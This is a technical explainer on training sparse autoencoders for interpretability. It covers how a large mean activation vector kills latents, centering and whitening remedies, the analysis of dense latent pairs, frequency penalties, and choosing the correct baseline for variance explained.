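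Training therefore takes longer to revive dead latents when the raw length of μ is larger, while γ determines how many are dead at the start. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and start with about 98% of latents dead, but ‖μ‖ is about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in the ESM3 layer. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in the ESM3 layer.

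A rough calculation shows why the bias learns so slowly on AlphaFold3's hidden states. The states have 384 entries, so the typical entry of μ is about 4,000. At a learning rate of 0.0001, Adam usually changes a parameter by no more than about 0.0001 per step, so the bias entries could move by only about 10 in 100,000 steps. Dividing all the hidden states by a constant should let the bias reach the mean sooner without changing γ, which may be part of the reason that Anthropic's recipe works with biases that start at zero.

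Once the latents supply μ, they also shrink the reconstruction error that would have moved the bias. At γ = 20, when Simon and colleagues trained only the bias, it reached 99% of μ in about 120,000 steps. When they trained the latents as well, it reached only 87% after a million steps.

In the tied form, this competition can remove the gradient completely. Suppose a latent has the same direction u in the encoder and the decoder, and has an activation of 100 on every token. If we add 1u to the bias, the subtraction lowers the latent's activation to 99, while the bias adds 1u to the output. The reconstruction doesn't change, so the reconstruction loss has no gradient that would move the constant component from the latent to the bias. A penalty on activations would create one, but a plain top-k SAE has no such penalty.

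### What the auxiliary loss repairs

The usual remedies for dead latents don't target the bias. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* initializes the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adds an auxiliary loss that trains the most promising dead latents to predict the error left by the active ones. It reports up to 90% dead latents without any remedy, but only 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents when both are used.

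Simon and colleagues examined how this auxiliary loss works when γ is large. At γ = 20, most of the latents that had been excluded from the top k revived within 200,000 steps, with or without the loss. At first, the latents aligned with μ grow to supply it. Once they supply μ, their activations fall and other latents can enter the top k. This happened even when the researchers froze the bias. Latents that were dead because of the ReLU revived much more slowly, and never revived when the bias was frozen.

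The same fall in activations also kills some latents by pushing their inputs below zero. At γ = 20, these deaths offset about half of the revivals, and at γ ≥ 30 they offset nearly all of them. When γ is moderate, the auxiliary loss prevents many of these deaths because it gives a gradient to latents that have a positive input but aren't selected. It gives no gradient to a latent whose input is always negative, because it also applies the ReLU, and it doesn't make the bias learn faster.

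In layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, compared with about 25% with the auxiliary loss and almost none with centering. In the worst models, at least 75% of latents were dead even with the auxiliary loss.

Anthropic's 2025 recipe includes a different penalty that gives every inactive latent a gradient, even when the latent's input is negative. In principle, this can revive latents that the auxiliary loss does not.

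Dead latents can also have causes other than a long μ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list many standard SAEs trained on layer 20 of Gemma-7B, all with the same number of latents. The share of latents still alive at the end of training ranged from about 3% to nearly 100%, depending on the learning rate and the sparsity penalty. Since μ was the same in every run, it can't explain the differences. Simon and colleagues found that a strong enough sparsity penalty killed about 80% of latents in a centered SAE that had started with none dead.

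### What centering gains

Starting a tied bias at μ makes each latent's initial input w·(x − μ), which removes the constant shift. In ESM3, this reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start from 83% to almost zero.

Having more live latents is useful only if they represent something. For ESM3, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one latent could identify with an F1 score above 0.7 (F1 combines precision and recall).

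| Latents in the SAE | Concepts without centering | Concepts with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

With centering, an SAE with 2,048 latents identified more concepts than an uncentered one four times as large. Much of this advantage may come from having more live latents. In a similar uncentered SAE with 8,192 latents, only about 1,400 were alive, fewer than the smaller SAE's total of 2,048. Centering also brought the latents closer to the true directions, which are known for artificial data. At γ = 40, the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest latent was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without.

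Rescaling each token's hidden state is not a substitute for centering. LayerNorm reduced the share of dead latents in ESM3 to about 20%, but the resulting SAE identified fewer concepts than one trained without preprocessing. Centering also helped ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. In the image model DINOv2-L, it reduced the share of dead JumpReLU latents from 63% to zero. In AlphaFold3, a centered JumpReLU SAE also had no dead latents, but only because more than 640 were active at once, ten times the target.

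### Mean or geometric median

The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances to the data points, while the geometric median minimizes the sum of the distances themselves. Squaring gives distant points much more influence. If one token in a hundred has a norm of 1,000, it moves the mean by about 10. It moves the geometric median by only about 0.2 if the other 99 lie evenly around their center at a distance of 20.

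Simon and colleagues found that the mean and the geometric median nearly coincided in 15 of 19 models. In the other four, a few tokens with extreme norms made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the median. The table gives the share of latents dead at the start in one layer of each of these models.

| Model | No centering | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 58% | 92% | 0% |
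| DINOv3-7B | 88% | 59% | 2% |
| ModernBERT | 55% | 89% | 0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 35% | 88% | 0% |

In three of the four models, centering on the mean was worse than not centering at all, because it gave ordinary tokens a new offset. Two of those three are text models, so the problem isn't limited to images. Trimmed means, which leave out extreme values, worked about as well as the geometric median. If the SAE's training data excludes first tokens or other massive activations, an ordinary mean computed without them should also work.

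### Setting and checking the bias

The steps below apply to one layer at a time, since the share of dead latents in ESM3 ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

1. Apply LayerNorm to each token's hidden state and measure γ. Raw values can mislead when norms vary widely. In DINOv3-7B, layers with a higher raw γ actually tended to have fewer dead latents.
2. Estimate the center from the hidden states that the SAE will train on, after any scaling but without LayerNorm unless the SAE uses it. Simon and colleagues computed the geometric median from only 500 tokens. If it differs from the mean by a large fraction of ‖σ‖, look for tokens with extreme norms.
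3. In a tied SAE, set b to this center and c to zero. In an untied SAE, set b to the center and c to −Wb. Setting only b in an untied SAE centers the output but leaves every latent's input shifted by w·μ.
4. Before training, run about 100,000 held-out tokens through the SAE. Count the latents whose input is never positive separately from those that are sometimes positive but never enter the top k.
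5. During training, record how far b moves from μ.

If γ is below 1, centering will probably make little difference, but it takes almost no computation. A few layers keep many dead latents even after centering because their variance lies in very few directions. These layers need whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction.

If many latents in step 4 never have a positive input, b is probably wrong. We can use the formula to estimate how wrong. A tied bias leaves a shift of w·(μ − b) instead of w·μ, so the ratio to use is ‖μ − b‖/‖σ‖. If γ is 20 and b is 90% of μ, this ratio is 2, and the formula gives about 2% of latents dead by ReLU instead of 42%.

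Some drift during training is normal. When the biases have converged, the average reconstruction equals the average hidden state, so

b = μ − (f̄₁d₁ + … + f̄ₙdₙ),

where f̄ᵢ is the average activation of latent i and dᵢ is its decoder direction. Activations in a ReLU SAE are never negative, so b ends up at the reconstruction for a token with no active latents, which can differ from the average. A latent that is active on 10% of tokens with a strength of 5 moves b by 0.5 in the direction opposite to its own.

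The distance between the learned bias b and the mean μ matters for methods that treat b as the center of the data. Chatzoudis and colleagues steer an image model by amplifying each input's deviation from b. If b is still far from μ, their method amplifies part of the shared vector along with what is distinctive about the image.

To check whether drift is a problem, we can project each latent's average contribution f̄ᵢdᵢ onto μ/‖μ‖. Small contributions from many rarely active latents are the ordinary drift that the formula describes. If instead most of the total comes from a few latents that are active on nearly every token, those latents are supplying μ in place of the bias.

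## Handling the dense signal that a bias leaves behind

Setting an SAE's bias to μ prevents the dead latents that μ would otherwise cause, but the bias adds the same vector to every reconstruction, so it can't represent differences between tokens. If hidden states share a direction but differ in length, the amount of that direction still varies between tokens after centering, and the SAE needs latents to represent it.

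### What centering leaves along μ

Suppose three tokens have hidden states 20u, 30u and 40u, where u is the unit vector in the mean direction. Their mean is 30u, so centering leaves −10u, 0 and 10u. Latent activations can't be negative, so a latent with decoder direction u can reconstruct the third centered state but not the first, which needs a latent with direction −u. Real hidden states also have content in other directions, but that doesn't affect the argument.

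| Hidden state | After centering | Activation along u | Activation along −u | Single latent along u, bias at 20u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20u | −10u | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 30u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 40u | 10u | 10 | 0 | 20 |

The last column shows another solution, in which the bias moves down to 20u. A single latent is then enough, but it is active on every token except the shortest, and the bias no longer equals μ. A penalty on the sum of activations would be lower for the opposite pair, whose activations add up to 6.7 per token on average, compared with 10 for the single latent. This penalty is lowest when the bias is at the median coordinate, because the median minimizes the average absolute distance.

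More generally, suppose a hidden state is x = s(μ + r), where s is the token's scale, which averages 1, and r is its own content, which averages zero and is independent of s. Then

x − μ = (s − 1)μ + sr.

The first term is a positive or negative multiple of μ. If s has a standard deviation of 0.15 and ‖μ‖ is 30, the coordinate along u has a standard deviation of 4.5 and a variance of about 20. With ‖σ‖ = 20, this one direction has 5% of the total variance. The average direction in a 400-dimensional hidden state has 0.25%, so two latents along u and −u would reduce the reconstruction error far more than most pairs could.

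### Checking the link to observed latents

This calculation predicts that an SAE trained on states with a long μ and uneven norms will have two dense latents, one along μ and one against it, whose activations track the token's norm. SAEs do contain many dense latents in opposite pairs, but the pairs alone don't confirm the prediction, because an SAE needs two latents to represent any signed quantity that is present on most tokens.

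*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that dense latents are unusually similar in direction to the SAE's bias vector. If the bias is close to μ, some of these latents may represent norm. But a dense latent can also create this similarity itself, because it shifts the converged bias in the direction opposite to its own, unless an equally active latent pointing the opposite way cancels the shift. The absolute cosine similarity between the latent and the bias can then be high even if μ has no component along the latent.

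We can check the prediction by comparing the latents with μ itself:

1. Estimate μ without first tokens and compute its cosine similarity with every dense latent's decoder direction.
2. For the opposite pair closest to μ, subtract one latent's activation from the other's to get a single signed value per token.
3. Correlate that value with the token's norm, and separately with its position in the text, since norm and position may be related.

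A pair close to μ would support the prediction if its signed value varied with norm at a fixed position. If the value varied with position but not norm, the pair would instead represent position along the mean direction.

### Dense latents in Gemma 2 2B

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed study of dense latents, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They mainly examined the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but trained their own top-k SAEs to test whether dense latents are a by-product of training. They trained one on layer 25, the last layer, and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They then set every hidden state's component in that subspace to zero and trained a new SAE on the result.

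The new SAE had far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect. The results were similar with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't remove dense latents either, and their number settled within about 100,000 steps.

Dense latents therefore come from something in the hidden states. The control doesn't show what makes their subspace special, because dense latents probably account for more variance than an equal number of ordinary ones. A control that removed the same amount of variance would show whether the subspace matters because it is dense or because it accounts for more variance.

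The experiment also doesn't isolate μ, because setting a subspace to zero removes both its constant part and its variation between tokens, as projecting out the mean direction does. Some of the original dense latents may have supplied part of μ that the bias hadn't learned, while others may have represented the variation. Fixing each coordinate in the subspace at its average instead would remove only the variation. If dense latents still didn't return, they would have represented variation rather than μ.

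To find opposite pairs, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions, then took each latent's highest score with any other latent. Similarities of −0.95 and −0.96, for example, give 0.91. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two nearly identical latents would also score high, but the researchers found no such duplicates. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in both top-k and JumpReLU SAEs.

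They sorted the dense latents into classes with automated tests.

| Class | What the latents track |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context | Which of the text's main ideas is current, mostly in the middle layers |
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads its next-token prediction |
| Letters | The first letter of possible next tokens, only in the last layer |
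| Word class | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, mostly in early layers |
| First principal component | Position along the direction of greatest variance |

The context latents have no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair in layer 12 separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer, while in another the same pair separated healthcare from press conferences. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and had a language model judge which latent's examples each continuation resembled. For the pairs that responded best to steering, it labelled 2–5% of continuations unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53–80% when they came from other texts. These pairs may work like registers that mark the current topic, though the researchers can't rule out that they encode a general property that is hard to describe.

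The entropy latents show how a model can use norm. They lie largely in the ten directions that have the weakest effect on the output layer, so they barely affect the logits directly. But they lengthen the hidden state, which makes the final normalization shrink everything else. Suppose the rest of the state has norm 30 and gives two tokens a logit difference of 5. Adding a vector of norm 40 at right angles raises the total norm to 50 and reduces the difference to 3, which lowers the odds between the tokens from 148:1 to 20:1. Removing one such pair in Gemma made its predictions less spread out, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the normalization factor fixed. Variation in norm can therefore carry information that the model uses, although these latents need not point along μ.

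In Gemma, an opposite pair of latents also rebuilt most of the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. The other dense latents didn't lie mainly in the top five components, although *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (2025) describes dense latents in general as aligned with the principal directions of variance. Changing the SAE's size or sparsity neither removed the pair nor added many others like it. If norm accounts for most of the variance at a layer, the first component should point along μ, and this pair would be the predicted norm pair. Measuring the cosine similarity between μ and the first component would test this.

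Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents. They also note that even real dense signals may not match single latents, because an SAE can reconstruct signals that occur together on most tokens equally well from latents that mix them. If a layer tracks both sentence position and paragraph position, for example, one pair of latents can represent their sum and another their difference. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found the same ambiguity in SAEs retrained from different random starting points, which kept the same dense subspace but had different individual latents. The subspace is therefore a better object of study than any one dense latent.

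### Mixtures and frequency penalties

Some dense latents may not represent dense signals. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. *Feature hedging*, a forum post, describes how the reconstruction loss can cause such mixing when features are correlated, especially in narrow SAEs.

For example, suppose an SAE latent is active exactly when feature A is present. Feature B is present on 80% of tokens with A but only 20% of tokens without it, and the SAE has no latent for B. The decoder direction that minimizes squared error is the difference between the average states with and without A, which is A + 0.6B. The latent therefore adds some of B whenever A is present, even on tokens without B.

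If dense latents are mostly mixtures, discouraging them could give a clearer dictionary. An ordinary sparsity penalty doesn't do this, because it limits L0, the average number of active latents per token. L0 equals the sum of the latents' activation frequencies, so one latent that is active on half of all tokens adds as much to L0 as 50 latents that are each active on 1%.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. If latent i is active on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, the new penalty is proportional to

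Σ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀),

where p₀ sets the frequency at which the squared term begins to dominate. With p₀ = 0.1, the latent that is active on half of all tokens costs 3, while the 50 rare latents together cost 0.55.

They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty largely eliminated dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard penalty, but still compared favorably with top-k and gated SAEs. They report the size of this drop in reconstruction quality only in words and graphs, so anyone adopting the method should measure it on their own data.

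To measure interpretability, they had a language model explain each latent from examples and then predict its activations on new text. A plain average over latents showed no clear pattern, but when they weighted each latent by how often it activates, the new penalty tended to score better than the standard one. The weighting matters because a few uninterpretable dense latents can contribute much of the reconstruction, yet thousands of rare, interpretable latents outweigh them in a plain average.

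However, the penalty can make an SAE look sparser without improving its description of the hidden states. For example, at p₀ = 0.1, the opposite pair along μ has a total penalty of 6 when each latent is active on half of all tokens. If the SAE replaces each latent with ten copies that are active in different contexts, each on 5% of tokens, the total penalty falls to 1.5. The 20 latents represent the same signal with the same L0, but none of them is dense.

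Smith and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and are unsure whether to remove dense latents at all. A commenter objected that such latents might be the basis directions of a dense subspace, and one of the researchers agreed that the penalty might be targeting the wrong thing. Smith and colleagues didn't test the penalty on downstream tasks such as steering.

The evidence from retraining is stronger than the evidence for the penalty because it shows that dense latents depend on a particular part of the hidden states, but it doesn't show that the latents describe that part well. A dense subspace can be real even if the individual latents in it are mixtures, and a penalty would then only change how the mixtures are divided. Comparing the decoder directions before and after adding the penalty would help detect this. Many new latents with nearly the same direction as an old dense one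 would suggest that the old one had been split.

### What each remedy removes

The remedies differ in which part of the leftover signal they remove and in what the SAE can no longer represent.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One scalar per layer | Differences in scale between layers | Nothing, but differences between tokens remain |
| Per-token normalization | Differences in norm between tokens | Each token's norm, unless stored separately |
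| Frequency penalty | Dense latents | Some reconstruction accuracy |
| PCA whitening | Differences in variance between directions | The original weighting of errors |
| Initialization in the active subspace | Latents that start in low-variance directions | Nothing in the data, but it can fail at very low rank |
| Predicting from an earlier layer | Content that the earlier layer predicts | A complete description of the later layer on its own |

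Dividing each layer's hidden states by a single scalar is useful because norms usually grow with depth. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post, explains why this growth matters for SAEs whose loss is the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of activations. The squared error grows faster with the norm than the penalty does, so in a layer with 4.9 times the norm, the same penalty coefficient penalizes activations about a fifth as strongly. The division corrects this, but in the three-token example, dividing by 30 turns −10u, 0 and 10u into −0.33u, 0 and 0.33u, so the SAE still needs an opposite pair.

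The post's own design goes further by limiting every activation to between 0 and 1. In small tests on GPT-2's feed-forward outputs, activation size no longer clearly increased with a layer's norm, but reconstruction was slightly worse and training took longer.

Normalizing each token would make 20u, 30u and 40u identical, so centering afterwards would leave nothing. In real data, tokens also have content of their own, so some variation along u remains. If μ has norm 30 and a token's own content is orthogonal to it, the normalized coordinate along u is 0.95 when the content has norm 10 and 0.71 when it has norm 30. This remaining signal measures how far the token's direction is from the mean direction, and it may still produce a dense pair.

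Normalizing a hidden state discards only its norm, and the next block rescales the state anyway. The entropy latents' effect depends on the proportions between parts of the state, which normalization preserves. But the norm determines how much a later block's output will turn the state, so we need it to put a reconstruction back into the model. We can save each token's norm and multiply the reconstruction by it. We also have to compute the mean from the normalized states.

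### When a few directions hold most of the variance

In some layers, the variation around μ is so concentrated that latents die even after centering. The most extreme case Simon and colleagues found is Evo1, a DNA sequence model in which 4 of the 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Centering reduced the share of latents dead at the start of training from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead at the end.

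All of the deaths that remain after centering come from competition for the top k. The input to a latent with encoder direction w has variance wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. In Evo1, almost all of that variance comes from the latent's weights on four components. A latent with small weights on those components has an input that barely varies, so others always outrank it. Latents with larger weights can also be outranked if another latent follows the same pattern with greater amplitude and so peaks higher on the same tokens. Surviving latents had a median input variance 2.9 times that of the dead ones.

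PCA whitening removes this imbalance by expressing the states in principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation. It reduced the initial share of dead latents to zero in every model that Simon and colleagues tested. Dividing each original coordinate by its standard deviation reduced the share in Evo1 only to 49%, because the coordinates are strongly correlated and rescaling them separately does not remove the correlations.

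Partial whitening can be enough to keep latents from starting out dead. Simon and colleagues replaced each component's variance λ with λ^(1−α), where α = 0 changes nothing and α = 1 is full whitening. In Evo1, no latents started out dead once α reached about 0.6, which shrinks a 1,000-fold difference in variance to 16-fold.

Whitening also changes how much each error counts. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and another 0.1. Before whitening, missing half of the first direction's variance adds 50 to the squared error, while missing all of the second's adds only 0.1. After full whitening, the same errors add 0.5 and 1. The SAE then has to represent weak directions as accurately as strong ones, and the weakest may contain mostly noise. Still, Simon and colleagues report that Saraswatula and Klindt (2025) found that whitening improved latents on SAEBench, a set of standard SAE tests,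 and attributed the improvement to an easier optimization problem. This result is a reason to try whitening even in layers without dead latents.

Active Subspace Initialization, which Simon and colleagues attribute to Wang and colleagues (2025), leaves the data and the loss unchanged. It projects the SAE's starting weights onto the leading principal components, so every latent starts in directions with substantial variance. The method worked on attention outputs with an effective rank of 1,000 to 2,400. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the components' variance shares, so it equals m if m components share the variance equally. Evo1's effective rank is about 3. In Evo1, one or two components dominate even among the leading ones, and the method prevented latents from dying only when it used one or two components. All latents then start on one line or in one plane, which defeats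 the purpose of a large dictionary.

Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank, measured after applying LayerNorm to each token, is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. Their results show that this threshold is only a warning sign. Eight of the layers they list are below it, including one from Evo1. Of the other seven, three had at most 2.3% of latents dead at the start with centering alone, while four, all first layers of protein or image models, had 21–26%.

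Every text model on the list was far above the threshold, with values from 20% for ModernBERT-Large to 46% for GPT-2, and none had dead latents after centering. Qwen3-8B might be an exception, because two components capture 98% of its variance at one layer. That implies an effective rank of at most about 2.6, or 0.06% of its 4,096 dimensions, which is as extreme as Evo1's. But massive activations may cause that low figure, so determining whether Qwen3 needs whitening would require computing the effective rank after LayerNorm.

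### Coding the dense part separately

Dense latents use up some of the k activations that a top-k SAE allows per token. With k = 64, ten pairs of opposite latents use 10 of the 64 activations if one latent in each pair is active on every token. Sun and colleagues suggest designing SAEs that set aside capacity for dense subspaces.

One possible form is

x̂ = b + Ua + Df, with a = Uᵀ(x − b).

Here U contains a few perpendicular unit vectors, and a contains the token's coordinates along them, which can be negative. The term Df is an ordinary sparse dictionary trained on what is left. To handle norm alone, U could contain just the mean direction. For other dense signals, it could span the dense latents of an earlier SAE. Sun and colleagues already built the sparse half of such a design when they retrained an SAE on states without the dense subspace. Adding that subspace back as signed coordinates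 would complete it.

In Evo1, U could contain the four leading components, so the SAE would only have to represent the remaining 1% of the variance. That could prevent the competition without whitening, provided this 1% is spread more evenly.

The coordinates in a have no natural axes, because rotating U gives the same reconstruction. Interpreting them would require further analysis, such as finding the direction within the subspace that best predicts position. The split also removes part of any sparse feature that overlaps with the subspace. A feature with a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a direction in U loses a quarter of its squared length. After training, regressing the original hidden states on the latents' activations can estimate the missing part.

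In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) separate out a different dense part of the signal, the part that an earlier layer predicts. They fit a matrix A and a constant vector c so that A times the earlier hidden state plus c approximates the later one, then train the later layer's SAE on the remainder. The constant accounts for μ, and the matrix can remove differences in norm that persist across layers.

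For example, suppose three tokens have coordinates of 10, 15 and 20 along some direction at an early layer, and 21, 29 and 40 at a later one. Subtracting the later layer's mean of 30 leaves −9, −1 and 10. The best linear prediction of the later coordinate is 1.9 times the early one plus 1.5, and subtracting that instead leaves only 0.5, −1 and 0.5.

They tested this on four layers of Pythia-1.4B and several sets of layers in Gemma-2-9B. In Pythia, the method explained 78–86% of the variance, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs. But when they replaced all four layers' states with reconstructions, each computed from the model's unmodified states, the method gave better predictions than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level. With 320 active latents, the loss was 2.40, close to the original model's 2.26.

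When layers were replaced in sequence, so that each replacement changed the inputs to later ones, the new method did better than ordinary SAEs with 160 or more active latents but worse with few. In Gemma, with 160 active latents, the loss rose by 0.74–1.09 with the new method and by 1.59–2.37 with ordinary SAEs.

The method did worse at removing unwanted correlations. In that test, the researchers switched off latents linked to a misleading attribute and checked whether a classifier kept the useful information. Ordinary SAEs usually scored higher in Pythia, possibly because a concept carried forward from an earlier layer has no latent of its own in the later dictionary. Dense signals such as text position may also lack latents there, so we would have to study them at the earlier layer or in the predicted part. The first layer in the set has no predictor, so it gets only ordinary centering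 and keeps its dense signal. Poduval and colleagues evaluated reconstruction and interventions rather than how often latents were active, so their results don't show whether the method reduces the number of dense latents.

### Measuring variance explained against the mean

The most common score for an SAE's reconstruction is the share of variance it explains, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to a baseline. The right baseline is the error from always predicting μ, which is ‖σ‖². Some calculations instead use the average squared norm of the hidden states, ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖², which is the error from always predicting zero. An SAE can then score well by always outputting μ.

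| ‖μ‖ | ‖σ‖ | SAE | Average squared error | Score against zero | Score against μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | Outputs only μ | 400 | 69% | 0% |
| 30 | 20 | Learns differences between tokens | 100 | 92% | 75% |
| 200 | 20 | Outputs only μ | 400 | 99.0% | 0% |
| 200 | 20 | Learns differences between tokens | 100 | 99.8% | 75% |

In the last two rows γ is 10, about the value implied for Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. Measured against zero, an SAE that represents nothing about individual tokens scores 99%, and a useful one scores less than a percentage point more. We can convert between the two scores with

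score against zero = R² + (1 − R²) × score against μ,

where R² is ‖μ‖² divided by the average squared norm.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on all layers of a model. They divided the squared error by the variance of the hidden states, partly so that layers with large norms wouldn't dominate training. This gives the score against μ if each coordinate's variance is computed across tokens. Using the variance of the entries within one token's vector, which reflects its norm, would bring back the zero baseline. Scoring an SAE shared between layers also requires a separate mean for each layer. With a single mean for all layers, the SAE could improve its score just by encoding which layer a state came from.

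Even with the correct baseline, an SAE can score well while reconstructing ordinary tokens poorly. Suppose 1% of tokens have a norm of 1,000 and all point the same way, while the rest have ‖μ‖ = 30 and ‖σ‖ = 20. The total variance is then about 10,300. An SAE that outputs one constant for the long tokens and another for all the rest has an average squared error of 396, which gives a score of 96% against μ. It needs only one latent, active on 1% of tokens. Leaving out the long tokens reduces the score to zero.

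Dense signals can raise the score in the same way. In Evo1, a reconstruction from four components would score 99% while capturing nothing in the other 4,092. It therefore helps to compare the score with that of the leading principal components alone, using as many as there are dense directions. The model's loss is also worth reporting, since Poduval and colleagues' SAEs explained less variance but often preserved the model's predictions better.

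### Choosing a remedy

The following procedure starts with a centered SAE and changes the data only if a measurement calls for it.

1. Leave out first tokens and others with extreme norms, then measure the variance along u. If it is close to ‖σ‖² divided by the number of dimensions, norm differences are unlikely to need their own latents.
2. Apply LayerNorm to each token and compute the effective rank. If it is below about 2% of the dimensions, count the dead latents in an untrained, centered SAE. If many remain, try partial whitening before full whitening.
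3. Train the SAE and list the latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Group opposite pairs and compare their signed values with norm, position and the entropy of the model's predictions.
4. If a pair tracks norm and norm isn't of interest, normalize each token and store its norm. If it tracks something else, keep it and treat the pair as one signed coordinate.
5. If dense latents remain unexplained, train a second SAE from a different random starting point. A subspace that returns is worth studying or coding separately. If it doesn't return, a frequency penalty is a reasonable experiment, as long as the dense latents don't just split into rarer copies.
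6. If the goal is to replace several layers at once, compare ordinary SAEs with ones trained on the remainder after predicting from an earlier layer.

Each step should be compared at the same L0, on the same held-out tokens, using the score against μ in the original, unwhitened space. Scores computed after whitening or subtracting a prediction have a different baseline, so a higher score there doesn't necessarily mean a better reconstruction.
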